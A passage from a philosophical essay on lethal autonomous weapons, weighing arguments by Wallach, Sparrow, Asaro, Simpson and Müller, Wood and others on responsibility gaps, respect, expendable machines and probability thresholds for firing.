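Wallach, Colin Allen and Noel Sharkey all signed the Berlin Statement, agreeing that machines shouldn't decide to use force against people and that a person must answer for each decision. Allen and Wallach also wrote an article together, *Framing Robot Arms Control* (2013), which Wallach cites in support of the presidential order. These joint texts don't commit Allen to everything Wallach wrote alone, such as the claim that the weapons are wrong in themselves or the detailed rule of 2017.

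Sharkey differs from Wallach more visibly. He helped found ICRAC to get governments talking about arms control, an approach that Wallach dismissed before coming back to it. He also stresses how badly the machines would perform. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), a philosophical defence of such weapons, cites him as arguing that the weapons would put civilians at greater risk than human soldiers do. The founding statement that Sharkey wrote with his three colleagues also proposes limits on remotely piloted weapons, whereas Wallach wrote in 2015 that these are not what worries him.

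The allies also disagree about whether their principle is already law. Wallach says it is arguably implicit in IHL, and he cites the philosopher Asaro in support. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by the person who presented the first version of the Berlin Statement, argues that the signatories were declaring a new principle. According to the essay, lawmakers had never faced the threat of machines that decide to kill, so nobody should expect to derive an answer from their rules. The disagreement matters for Wallach's order because a president can declare that a weapon violates existing law only if existing law covers it.

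### What makes it wrong in itself?

Sparrow, who teaches at Monash University, explained the category of *mala in se* in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs (2016). It covers weapons that nobody should ever use, perhaps not even to avoid losing a war, and that don't become acceptable when an army aims them at the right people. Poison gas and rape as a weapon of war are traditional examples. Wallach's case for adding autonomous weapons to the list comes down to this:

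1. Machines lack discrimination, empathy, and the judgement to weigh civilian deaths against military gains.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its actions.
3. Only moral agents should make life-and-death decisions about humans.
4. So a human must initiate any attack that may kill people.

The argument also needs machines not to be moral agents, which Wallach infers from their poor judgement and their inability to bear responsibility.

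The claim about judgement depends on what machines can do, so advances in engineering may make it false. Sparrow expects it to weaken where targets are easy to tell apart. He thinks software might well learn to distinguish a military submarine from a civilian one, and he can imagine future machines being better than people at telling a fighter from an airliner in fast air combat. Simpson and Müller add the examples of tanks and artillery pieces, which differ from ordinary vehicles in shape and the heat they give off.

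The ICRAC essay describes a case that poses a problem for anyone who opposes autonomous weapons because machines have poor judgement. Suppose engineers give a homing missile the ability to detect people near its target and divert to open ground if it finds any. In effect, the missile now decides whether to kill. Even if it often decides wrongly, it seems better than a missile that can't abort at all.

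Proportionality is harder to automate because there is no agreed scale for comparing civilian deaths with military advantage. But the essay points out that human commanders also have little guidance beyond examples and court precedents, which programmers could put in a database. Reviewers could later judge the machine's decisions the same way they judge a commander's.

Empathy is the human capacity that engineers are least likely to reproduce in a machine, so the argument depends on why empathy matters. If it matters because it leads soldiers to hold their fire, a machine that held its fire just as often would do as well. But if it matters even when it saves nobody, the argument is about who is entitled to decide to kill, regardless of how well a machine performs.

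If autonomous killing is wrong in itself, the reason can't be that machines have poor judgement, because that objection would no longer apply once their judgement improved. People would still think poison gas was wrong even if it could be aimed better. The unpredictability that Wallach added in 2015 can't be the reason either, because, as he says himself, predictability comes in degrees. He even expects strategists to accept the risks of less powerful autonomous weapons, given how unreliable people are.

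Wallach calls it highly speculative that robots could one day behave better than soldiers, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others think, and he says that war is no place to test the idea. This is a good reason not to buy weapons that are only promised to behave better, but it would no longer hold if there were evidence that they did. Wallach adds that if robots ever become ethical actors that can answer for what they do, we can discuss whether they are still machines or deserve some form of personhood. His principle therefore reserves the decision to kill for moral agents, and for humans alone only as long as there are no other moral agents.

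### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

Nobody can hold a rifle responsible either, so the responsibility premise also needs the claim that no person can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) is the best-known attempt to show this. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Prosecutors would charge a pilot who did this with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when there is no pilot.

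- *The designers* built a system that learns from experience, so they could neither control nor predict what it would do.
- *The commander* sent it out but didn't order this attack, and officers aren't usually to blame when a subordinate disobeys.
- *The machine* can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer, it would probably be a moral agent whose own life counted, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nothing.

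This leaves a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow thinks the laws of war require someone to answer for each killing, so an army may not use a weapon that will regularly produce such gaps. He compares using such a weapon to using child soldiers, who are independent enough to disobey orders but don't understand enough to take full blame.

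Simpson and Müller argue that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow. Nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings by children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible for the crash. In the same way, a commander who sends out a machine that is nearly but not quite competent is responsible because it isn't competent. This seems right. Sparrow excuses the officer in his example too easily, since an officer who knows that a subordinate may bomb surrendering soldiers shouldn't send him out.

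For the remaining case, a machine that works well but not perfectly, Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering. A bridge has a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable it ought to be given what it costs, what it is for and whom its failure would hurt. If a bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-tonne lorry over it despite a five-tonne limit, the driver is to blame. But if people die because the river rose to a height it reaches once in 300 years, and nobody could reasonably have asked for a bridge that would withstand it, no one is at fault.

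An autonomous weapon could have a tolerance level too, such as one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants. A maker who sold a weapon that exceeded this level would be to blame, as would an officer who used a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in, or a government that licensed one without proper tests. If everyone had done their job, no one would be to blame for the civilians attacked within that level. Someone might still be responsible in the weaker sense of owing compensation. A company that sells a malaria drug with a known risk of hallucinations may owe compensation to a patient who has them, even though it did nothing wrong in selling the drug.

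So Simpson and Müller have narrowed the gap without closing it, and they argue that what remains is tolerable. They have to show that this is fair to the civilians on the other side, who never agreed to the risk. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths.

- One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. These people can object that others are gaining at their expense.
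- Another removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the other ten million. It brings 10 expected deaths, and although the benefit is unequal, nobody is worse off.

Autonomous weapons would resemble the second policy if they took the attacker's soldiers out of danger and put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would. Simpson and Müller make this a condition of using them, and they also require that the risk to civilians be as low as technology allows. They think some autonomous weapons would meet these conditions, especially in the air, under water and in places where hardly anyone lives, but they don't claim that such weapons would do so everywhere.

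The demand for the lowest feasible risk may still require a human to check targets. If a weapon with a working radio link makes fewer mistakes when a person checks its targets, an army that leaves the person out has failed to take a reasonable precaution. But if the person only adds mistakes, the same demand counts against human approval. Either way, the answer depends on measured error rates, and someone who calls the weapons wrong in themselves wants to avoid that.

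Wallach's doubts about testing are a stronger objection here than they were as an independent argument, because a tolerance level means little if nobody knows how often the weapon fails. In 2017 he argued that every corrected error and every new feature can change a system's behaviour, so testing would have to start again, and that nobody can keep retesting a weapon that goes on learning. This is a strong objection to weapons that learn in the field. It is weaker against software that the maker freezes before testing, though old test results can suddenly become worthless if an enemy discovers a new kind of camouflage.

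In another reply to Sparrow, Schieman denies that there is a gap. Schieman argues that the weapon is a tool that deserves neither praise nor blame, and that our moral understanding of war is enough to work out whom to blame for any wrongful killing. The ICRAC essay answers that a commander can't accept responsibility in advance for attacks in circumstances that nobody can fully foresee, and that anyone who claims to do so is only pretending. But officers routinely take responsibility for soldiers whose actions they can't fully foresee, by training them, limiting their orders and stepping in when things go wrong. A commander can do at least some of this with a machine.

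Wallach's own plan also makes it hard for him to rely on the responsibility gap. His tenth point requires that whoever deploys a weapon under an exception be held accountable for it. If someone can be held accountable for a robot guarding refugees, the same should be possible for a robot attacking a trench. The responsibility premise therefore supports requiring a named person to answer for each weapon, as the Berlin Statement does, more than it supports banning the weapons.

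### Can a commander delegate the authority to kill?

Asaro argues that the authority to start lethal force can't legitimately pass to an automated process, however well it performs and even if someone can be held responsible for the result. An army delegates authority from the commander-in-chief down to the private, but at every level the person who receives it also takes on the duty to judge whether force is right in this case, and the superior keeps a duty to oversee them. A machine can't take on the duty to judge, so a commander who hands it the decision has stopped performing that duty.

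Asaro supports this by comparing war with a court. A defendant's right to due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits the case, and to appeal to a person who can understand the answer. A program that produced better verdicts than judges still wouldn't give the defendant those rights. He thinks killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the particular life at stake. If engineers build software that separates civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, it should advise the soldiers.

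To show what such judgement involves, he uses the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian loses protection by taking part in the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and support one side against the other. Whether a man carrying a box towards a checkpoint meets these tests depends on what is in the box, what he means to do with it, and perhaps on whether someone is forcing him. A program would need to understand a good deal about people to judge this, but much less to recognise a warship, so this part of the argument is far stronger for attacks on people than for attacks on objects.

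The comparison with a court has an obvious weakness, because enemy soldiers don't get a hearing. The law lets an army kill them, even while they sleep, because they are combatants, and nobody has to consider what any one of them has done. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't think about the particular men in it. Asaro wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force. If that means considering each life individually, most artillery fails the test. If considering the attack as a whole is enough, an officer who releases a radar-hunting munition over an area she has studied carefully may pass.

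Asaro considers a human decision necessary but not sufficient, since the person also needs time, training and information. Someone who approves targets from a list as they scroll up a screen may be no better than an automaton. By this standard, the Patriot crew who had about a minute to judge the British Tornado didn't really make a human decision, and neither would an operator with 2.5 seconds for each drone. In an example from Yale Scientific, an operator with enough time notices that the target is close to a funeral and decides not to strike.

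The advice that Asaro wants machines to give is also little help to a soldier who has lost contact with the weapon. The ICRAC essay concedes that sending a tiny robot into a building to find one armed man might endanger fewer bystanders than dropping a 500-pound bomb on the roof, but that the robot may be too small to carry a good video link. Anyone who rules out the robot has to accept the bomb or give up the attack.

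Someone who holds that only a person may decide to kill must sometimes accept more deaths. Sparrow acknowledges this. He says bombing an enemy kindergarten would be wrong even if it frightened the other side into surrender and saved lives overall. He warns that anyone who judges only by results, and also grants that future machines will be wonderful, has already conceded the argument. That is fair, but the kindergarten is an easy case because the attack is aimed at children. The rule against autonomous weapons also forbids attacks on soldiers whom the army may lawfully kill by other means, so its supporters need to explain why this particular means is so bad.

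### Does a shell show more respect?

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that the machine changes the relation between the killer and the person killed. He sets aside cases where nobody is responsible and supposes that the commander is the one who kills. He takes his standard from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him as a subject, in a way he could recognise. A soldier who shoots at an enemy can meet this standard because he treats the enemy as someone who threatens him and whom he has to fight. Sparrow thinks that a commander who sends a machine to find and kill whoever matches a description treats those people with disrespect. The ICRAC essay puts a similar idea in terms of dignity and claims a human right not to be killed on the decision of a machine.

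Artillery makes it hard to believe that autonomous weapons disrespect their victims in a way that accepted weapons do not. A shell is no more aware of its victims than a robot is, and the gunner may be many kilometres away and never learn who they were. A reply to Sparrow in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". Simpson and Müller agree that only nostalgia for an age of chivalry could make anyone reject artillery as disrespectful.

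Defenders of Sparrow's view could answer that someone chose to fire the shell at this trench on this morning, while nobody chose the people a roaming robot finds. This distinguishes the robot from the shell but not from the landmine, which nobody aims at anyone in particular either. They could reply that mines are disrespectful too, and most states have banned those designed to attack people. It is harder to explain why a dead soldier's dignity should depend on whether an officer chose his trench that morning or an area of several square kilometres the day before.

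The horror of being hunted by a machine may be reason enough to reserve the decision to kill for humans. Simpson and Müller suggest that many people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a robot. They compare this to shoppers who would rather pay more for something than pay less and have part of the money go to tax. But they expect the feeling to fade as robots become familiar, much as people got used to self-checkout tills.

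There is some evidence that the feeling exists. Salon cites a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which 55 per cent of a random sample of a thousand Americans opposed the development of autonomous weapons, including 39 per cent of the whole sample who were strongly opposed. The article's further claim, that 70 per cent of active military respondents rejected the weapons, probably rests on very few people, because a random sample of that size would include few serving soldiers. The poll doesn't show why people objected, which may have been out of concern for dignity or because they expected the robots to malfunction.

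Sparrow told Ethics & International Affairs that respect depends partly on convention, and that people could stop seeing it as disrespectful to send a robot to kill someone, though he doesn't think this is inevitable. People came to accept submarines, which many had once considered profoundly unethical, but became more opposed to poison gas. He wants people to strengthen the convention now, while opinion could still shift in either direction, and to make refusing such weapons part of what it means to be a good soldier.

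This is a coherent reason to adopt a rule, but it doesn't show that the weapons are wrong in themselves. Spitting at someone is a real insult, but only by convention, and a society in which it meant nothing wouldn't be making a moral mistake. Rape, by contrast, is wrong whatever a society's conventions are. If machine-initiated killing is disrespectful only as long as people regard it that way, then it is wrong only by convention, as spitting is. Wallach compares his proposal to the change in attitudes to slavery, which the Romans did not consider evil and civilised people now do. But most people today think that slavery was already wrong in Roman times and that the Romans failed to see it. Wallach and his allies have not yet found a reason to think that a robot killing legitimate targets is also wrong regardless of what people believe.

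## Does it matter that the machine can be destroyed without loss of life?

Most of the arguments for Wallach's rule concern what a machine can't do, such as weigh a death or answer for it. A simpler difference is that a machine can be destroyed without loss of life. A soldier who fires at a figure in a doorway may think the figure is about to kill him, and most people would excuse him if he were wrong. This excuse doesn't apply to a robot, which has no life of its own to protect. How much that matters depends on whether people who rely on the robot would suffer if it held its fire. When the robot's target is another machine, there may be no people on either side.

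### When only the machine is at risk

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers, partly because they don't need to protect themselves. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood explains why this helps, using the example of a young man with a rifle who may be about to fight or may only be cleaning it. A robot can move closer to look at him or hear what he is saying. A soldier who did the same would become an easy target, so nobody can reasonably demand that soldiers do it.

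The American record in Afghanistan suggests that using expendable machines would save lives. According to CNA (2018), a US research organisation, about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused there resulted from misidentification. In an area with daily attacks, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a firefight, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. An expendable machine could have approached the girls to check. It is less clear that a machine would have helped in another of CNA's cases, where a helicopter crew took aim at a convoy of women and children because the crew thought it was preventing an attack. The crew may well have feared for other people, in which case replacing it with a robot would not have removed the reason to hurry.

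If the machine is the only thing in danger, it should arguably let the other side shoot first. Amelia Retter (2024) suggests in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms* that these robots could wait until they come under fire, which would make pre-emptive shots unnecessary. A soldier can't safely do the same, because he may not survive the first shot.

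Courts already restrict when people may use deadly force to protect property. An Iowa couple, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened the bedroom door. It wounded a thief in the leg, and in 1971 the state's supreme court upheld the damages he had won, in *Katko v. Briney*, because the law values human safety above property. The owner might have pleaded self-defence if he had been asleep in that bedroom, but there was nobody in the house to defend, just as there is nobody to defend when a robot is alone in a street.

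A robot has no life to save, even under fire, so self-preservation can't justify its shooting back. Incoming fire matters only as evidence that the shooter is an enemy. John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, treats that evidence as sufficient. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he writes that incoming fire establishes hostile intent, so the robot may "kill the source". This will often be right on a battlefield, but in a town at night the shot may have come from a householder who saw an armed machine climb over his wall, or from friendly troops who mistook it for an enemy machine.

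The rule also lets an enemy who knows about it shoot first without being fired on, and a single grenade may destroy the robot before it can fire back. An army can tolerate losing one cheap scout this way. But if it loses every robot it sends down a street, it will eventually have to send soldiers, so losing machines can lead to deaths later. Arkin doesn't expect robots to fight alone. Writing for The World, an American radio programme, he described machines that work alongside troops on narrow jobs such as clearing buildings or dealing with snipers. Soldiers are probably close behind the robot in those jobs, so cases where only the machine is at risk may be rarer than they seem.

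Leys's later article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, cites Scharre's view that countries normally averse to autonomous weapons are more likely to deploy them in a crisis, to keep their soldiers out of danger. Scharre warns that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could fire when people wished it hadn't, and that deaths on the other side would make the crisis hard to defuse.

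Leys gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59. In October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges around it, and its crew thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that it was not an attack and refused to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo, even though he had his own life to protect. There would have been less reason for an uncrewed submarine to fire, since it had no crew to protect, but even if it were programmed to fire only when fired upon, its software might have classified the practice charges as an attack.

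### Soldiers may kill without being in danger

The comparison with the farmhouse fails in war, because soldiers are allowed to kill even when they are not in danger. Jeff McMahan's *War as Self-Defense* discusses the philosopher David Rodin's objection that national defence is hard to describe as many individuals defending themselves at once, since soldiers fighting a defensive war may use violence against people who pose no imminent threat to anyone. *Out of the loop*, a legal article on autonomous weapons, adds that the law of armed conflict balances a state's interest in winning against the interest in limiting harm, and has never aimed to ensure a "fair fight".

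If gunners who are in no danger may lawfully shell a barracks at night, a machine's attack on the same barracks can't be unlawful merely because the machine has no life to protect. States also have their own right of self-defence, separate from a soldier's. *Autonomous weapons and the right to self-defence* finds no legal ground for ruling out autonomous weapons in advance when a state exercises that right, and argues that legality depends largely on how people programmed the weapon and when they activated it.

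The self-defence argument is therefore strongest when it is unclear whether the person is a lawful target. Someone who kills a farmer in a ditch because he reasonably thought the farmer was about to shoot him may deserve no blame. A commander whose expendable robot kills the same farmer can't offer that excuse, because the robot could have waited. The commander has to show that waiting would have endangered somebody else, or that the evidence was already good enough.

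Soldiers sometimes spare people because they are safe enough to do so. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI draws on Michael Walzer's stories of "naked soldiers", in which someone who could lawfully shoot an enemy chooses not to. The institute places part of the value in the choice itself, which keeps war from becoming "a fully scripted process of organized violence". An army could programme its machines to spare soldiers who are bathing, and this would save the same lives, but on the institute's view the sparing would then be scripted too. Losing the choice seems to matter little, because software that spared every bathing soldier would do more good than snipers who spare a few.

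### Should an expendable machine shoot to wound?

Some philosophers think that if a machine can wait without risking lives on its own side, it should also be used less harshly against enemy soldiers. They appeal to a requirement of minimal force, which forbids doing more harm to enemy soldiers than the military aim requires. Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that the debate about autonomous weapons neglects this requirement and, with it, what combatants owe one another.

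Wood accepts that robots will aim better than people, process information faster and take risks that no soldier would. He argues that an army usually wins by causing casualties, which in American military usage means people who can no longer fight, whether or not they are dead. A robot that can move to a good position and shoot someone in the knee will rarely need to kill, and killing without need is wrong. Where killing does seem necessary, the robot can stop and ask a human. Anyone who wants the robot to kill on its own therefore has to show both that killing is sometimes necessary and that a person can't, or shouldn't, make that decision.

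Wood thinks the law supports the same conclusion. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, treats disabling enemy soldiers as enough for victory. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A report commissioned by the Red Cross proposed putting a weapon in this category if more than 25 per cent of its victims die in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital. Wood suspects that a very accurate machine programmed to aim at vital parts of the body would raise death rates far above the norm.

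The legal argument is weaker than the moral one. As Wood says, these treaties restrict weapons and don't require a soldier to aim at legs. A critic could reply that a robot with a rifle is just a rifle, and that where it aims is a targeting decision like any other. Wood answers that the weapon is the whole robot, including the software that aims it, so the rule for weapons covers the aiming too, but few governments are likely to read the treaties that way.

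The premise about aiming is also weak. Wood supports it partly with research on how well software plays war games, which is weak evidence that a robot could hit a running man in the knee. He admits that wounded people may die or keep fighting, and that if lethal robots really were more effective, the requirement of necessity wouldn't rule them out. His argument also works best for a robot that carries a gun. The one-way attack drones that both armies use in Ukraine carry explosives and can't aim for a knee. For these drones, minimal force is a better argument for letting people surrender, or for hitting an empty truck rather than its crew.

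Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers must ever capture an enemy they could kill. On a common view, soldiers may kill an enemy wherever they find him unless he offers to surrender. Some lawyers argue for a narrow exception when less force would clearly be enough. If the law recognised that exception, expendable machines would widen it, because no soldier would have to cross open ground to demand the enemy's surrender.

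### War without risk

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, thinks soldiers may kill because they accept the risk of being killed. In *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Library of Social Science, 2015), he describes war as reciprocal self-sacrifice, in which "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill". If one side no longer risks anything, its licence is in doubt. *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, his earlier article, concludes that such fighting must become policing, with different rules of engagement and institutions. Wood reads this as allowing an army in a very unequal conflict to use autonomous machines to arrest or disarm people but not to kill them. Attila Tarjáni, a Hungarian colonel, reused Kahn's phrase in *A kockázatmentes háború paradoxona* (2025) to describe how AI and robots may change warfare.

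Heller (2023) rejects the premise that only a combatant who risks sacrifice may decide to kill. The premise also leaves unclear whose risk counts. If every person who kills must be in danger from the person killed, then neither snipers nor out-of-range gun crews may kill. If it is enough for the two armies to endanger each other, then a Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian trench easily meets the condition, even if software picked the trench, because Russian drones are attacking Ukrainian soldiers at the same time. The second reading is more plausible, and under it Kahn's argument applies only to wars in which one side can hardly hurt the other.

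McMahan recounts that before NATO bombed Serbian forces over Kosovo in 1999, the deaths of eighteen American soldiers in Somalia had been a political liability for the Clinton administration, which gave almost absolute priority to avoiding more. NATO's pilots flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, and the intervening forces suffered no casualties. But from that height the pilots couldn't find, identify and hit targets as accurately, so NATO protected them partly by putting people on the ground at greater risk. An uncrewed aircraft would have eased this trade-off, because it could have flown low without endangering a pilot.

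Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that sparing one's own soldiers is a duty. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to deadly danger that doesn't help achieve the goal. On this principle, sending a crewed aircraft wrongs the pilot if a drone can do the job as well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones merely extend "a long historical trajectory" of moving warriors further from their enemies.

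IEET's *The Ethics of A.I. on the Battlefield Are Less Clear-Cut Than You* (2016) stretches this duty too far by describing it as a moral requirement to deploy autonomous drones. The title of Strawser's paper refers to "uninhabited aerial vehicles", and remote control keeps a pilot just as safe as autonomy does. The duty gives a commander a reason to send a machine in a soldier's place, but no reason to let the machine kill to save itself. Strawser's critics mostly have a different objection. According to Hall's summary, Jai Galliott, for example, thinks drone warfare violates proportionality, an objection that would also apply to remotely piloted drones.

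If Kahn is right that very unequal conflicts should follow the rules of policing, the machine's expendability matters much more in them, because police may generally kill only to stop a serious threat to a person, and a threat to a robot doesn't count. *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) discusses a proposal by San Francisco's police to use bomb disposal robots for deadly force against people, which was widely condemned. Press coverage tended to confuse these remotely controlled robots with autonomous weapons, but the same limit applies to both. An officer who steers a robot from behind a wall can't claim to have feared for his own life, so only danger to others could justify killing.

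### When people depend on the machine

An evacuation robot carrying a wounded soldier has someone to protect. Under the first Geneva Convention, military medics may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients against unlawful attack. The usual reason is that nobody can ask a medic to sacrifice himself, and Retter concedes that this doesn't apply to a robot. But the patient's life is still at stake, and he may be too badly hurt to defend himself. The Convention also protects empty ambulances, because people will need them later. Retter infers that a robot on its way to a casualty may defend itself for the sake of future patients.

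The permission is narrow. The robot couldn't shoot to resist capture or an inspection, and it would have to defend a wounded enemy even against its own army. If it fired in the wrong circumstances, it could lose its legal protection, which would leave its patients worse off than if it were unarmed. Retter therefore wants programmers to require a high degree of certainty before the robot uses force.

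We can calculate how high the threshold should be if every innocent life counts equally. Someone is approaching who is an attacker with probability *p*. An attacker who is allowed to pass kills *L* people on average. Shooting a harmless person kills one, and the attacker's own death isn't counted.

- Holding fire costs *pL* innocent lives on average.
- Firing costs 1 − *p* innocent lives on average.

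Firing saves more lives than it takes only when *pL* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *L*). The values of *L* below are invented.

| What the machine protects | *L* | Probability of attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, with almost no effect on anyone | 0.01 | 99 per cent |
| Itself, on its way to patients who might die waiting | 0.2 | 83 per cent |
| One patient, who would certainly die | 1 | 50 per cent |
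| A guard post where an attack would kill three people | 3 | 25 per cent |

The importance of losing a machine depends on who is relying on it, so an evacuation robot could move from the second row to the third by picking up a patient.

The machine's price is harder to account for. Wood notes that the money an army loses with an expensive machine could have helped people elsewhere. Suppose that $10 million would save one life. A $100,000 robot is then worth 0.01 lives and belongs in the first row. But a $30 million aircraft with nobody on board would be worth three lives, so by the same reasoning it could justifiably kill people who were three times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. Hardly anyone would let a museum guard kill on those odds to save a $30 million painting. It seems better to ignore the price and count only people who would predictably suffer if the machine were destroyed.

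A threshold of 25 per cent is uncomfortable even when the machine protects people. If the gun at the guard post fires at four people who each have a 25 per cent chance of being an attacker, on average it kills three harmless people and one attacker to save three soldiers. The totals balance, but the harmless people did nothing to bring this about. Under IHL, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. Simpson and Müller would reject adding up the deaths at all, because they argue from a "non-aggregative" just war theory, in which gains for some people don't simply cancel wrongs to others. The calculation is more useful as a minimum, because firing below the threshold is wrong even for someone who cares only about the number of innocent deaths, while firing above it may be wrong for other reasons.

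Expendability can raise the threshold for firing, because the machine can be hit by the first shot in place of the people it protects. Retter suggests that an evacuation robot could put itself between the patient and the gunfire, and try warnings and non-lethal means before it uses lethal force. Suppose a sentry robot could wait in this way and still prevent nine in ten of the deaths at the guard post. Waiting would then result in 0.3 deaths per attack, and the threshold for firing at once would rise from 25 to 77 per cent. That assumption may be realistic against a man with a rifle. Against a car bomb, the robot could not prevent the deaths by responding after the explosion, so the threshold would stay at 25 per cent.

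Even the low threshold requires very accurate sensors. Suppose one in a thousand people who walk up to the post is an attacker, and the software flags 99 per cent of attackers and only 1 per cent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, it flags 99 attackers and 999 harmless visitors, so only about 9 per cent of the people it flags are attackers. A flag is a good reason to give a warning or take a second look, but not to shoot.

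International humanitarian law (IHL) may not be the main law governing a post on a quiet border. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues that IHL is never the only law that governs autonomous weapons, and in many situations is not the main one. It contrasts human rights law, which requires each use of force to be judged individually, with IHL, which leaves scope for killing people by category. A sentry gun that shoots whoever crosses a line kills by category, and where human rights law governs, it is closer to the shotgun in the Iowa farmhouse than to an army's artillery.

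### Aiming at the bow and not the archer

Canning proposed to avoid much of this by having machines aim only at weapons. He wrote, "Let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". His motive was largely practical. He complained that armed forces effectively had to assign an operator to each armed machine to avoid accidental killings, which made large numbers of them too expensive.

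Under his scheme, the robot looks for weapons, warns the enemy that it is about to destroy one, and may use non-lethal force to separate him from it. The enemy can then choose whether to abandon the weapon or die using it. If commanders want to attack people, such as the enemy's leaders, they switch the robot to remote control.

Canning cites existing weapons as precedents, including Phalanx, Patriot, the CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk, all of which he says target "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". This is accurate for Phalanx when it shoots down a missile, but CAPTOR's torpedo would kill the dozens of people inside a submarine. Canning grants that people may still die "as a secondary consequence", but their deaths are hardly secondary if sinking the submarine necessarily kills them.

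He also notes that governments object much more to mines that target people than to mines that target tanks. But the reason he gives on the same slide is that anti-personnel mines stay deadly for decades, which concerns how long they last rather than whom they target.

Small arms are an even harder case. Canning quotes Major Craig Burton, an American military lawyer, who says that forces can often target a gun or the man holding it and "legally there's no difference". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) pointed out that a robot could then decide by itself to destroy a rifle, and the death of the man holding it would count as collateral damage.

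*Targeting people* (2019), by the weapons campaign group Article 36, explains that autonomous weapons would recognise people by "proxy indicators" such as contours and gestures. A rifle moving at chest height and walking pace strongly indicates a person carrying it, so software that targets rifles in effect targets people. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to *Meaningful human command* (2023), it also holds that people need to take part both in targeting and in applying force.

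Wallach's *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes exceptions for attacks on incoming missiles, and possibly on uncrewed submarines. These exceptions are safer because nobody is inside the target. But Wallach still demands real-time authorization whenever a target may hold people, so the weapon has to establish that nobody is on board. The Register pointed out that radar has trouble telling a crewed jet from a missile, and that those under attack may not survive waiting for a person to check. In 2003, a Patriot system destroyed a crewed Tornado jet after mistaking it for a missile.

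The calculation can include such mistakes. If a wrong shot would kill *n* people, firing saves more lives than it takes only when *p* is greater than *n*/(*n* + *L*). Suppose a ship would lose 30 sailors on average if a missile got through. If the only likely mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with a crew of two, the gun should fire at anything with more than about a 6 per cent chance of being a missile. If the mistake would be shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board, as many as died on Iran Air Flight 655, it should fire only if that chance is above about 91 per cent. A navy could reasonably leave the gun on automatic in mid-ocean during a war and take it off automatic under a civilian air route.

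An uncrewed submarine is slower than a missile, so there would often be time to ask a person whether to attack it. But a weapon under water may be unable to communicate with its operators. If it can't, the case for Wallach's exception depends on whether the weapon's sonar can tell an uncrewed submarine from a small crewed one. A navy could test this against its own vessels before relying on the exception.

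### Does expendability settle who should decide?

An operator who controls an expendable robot from a distant bunker cannot excuse a hasty shot by claiming to have feared for their life, and so has no better reason for one than the robot's own program would. The shoot-second rule and the threshold would apply as strictly to the operator as to the program. The fact that a machine is replaceable does not show that a person has to approve its attacks.

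Wallach's case is helped somewhat if the machine can be destroyed without loss of life, because that allows more time for a human decision. A common reason for leaving people out is that the machine can't wait for an answer, but a machine whose loss costs no lives often can. If its radio fails, it can hold fire or withdraw, even if it may be destroyed as a result. An army that skips human approval in this situation has to justify doing so by the military value of the attack, since it can't claim to be protecting anyone. The Berlin Statement would reject that justification, but many commanders would find it sufficient, especially if the target is clearly a tank.

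When people depend on the machine, waiting can kill them. An evacuation robot that comes under fire while its link is jammed can either let its patient die or shoot without approval. Wallach expects people to accept an exception for protecting refugees, and the case for protecting a wounded soldier is very similar. A person would still have to set the robot's threshold for firing in advance, which means deciding how many lives are likely to depend on the robot and how much doubt to tolerate. During the attack, a person or a program then has to estimate how likely it is that the approaching figure means harm. Whichever gets this wrong less often should make the estimate, regardless of the cost of replacing the robot.

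## Does a machine or a human make the better decision to fire?

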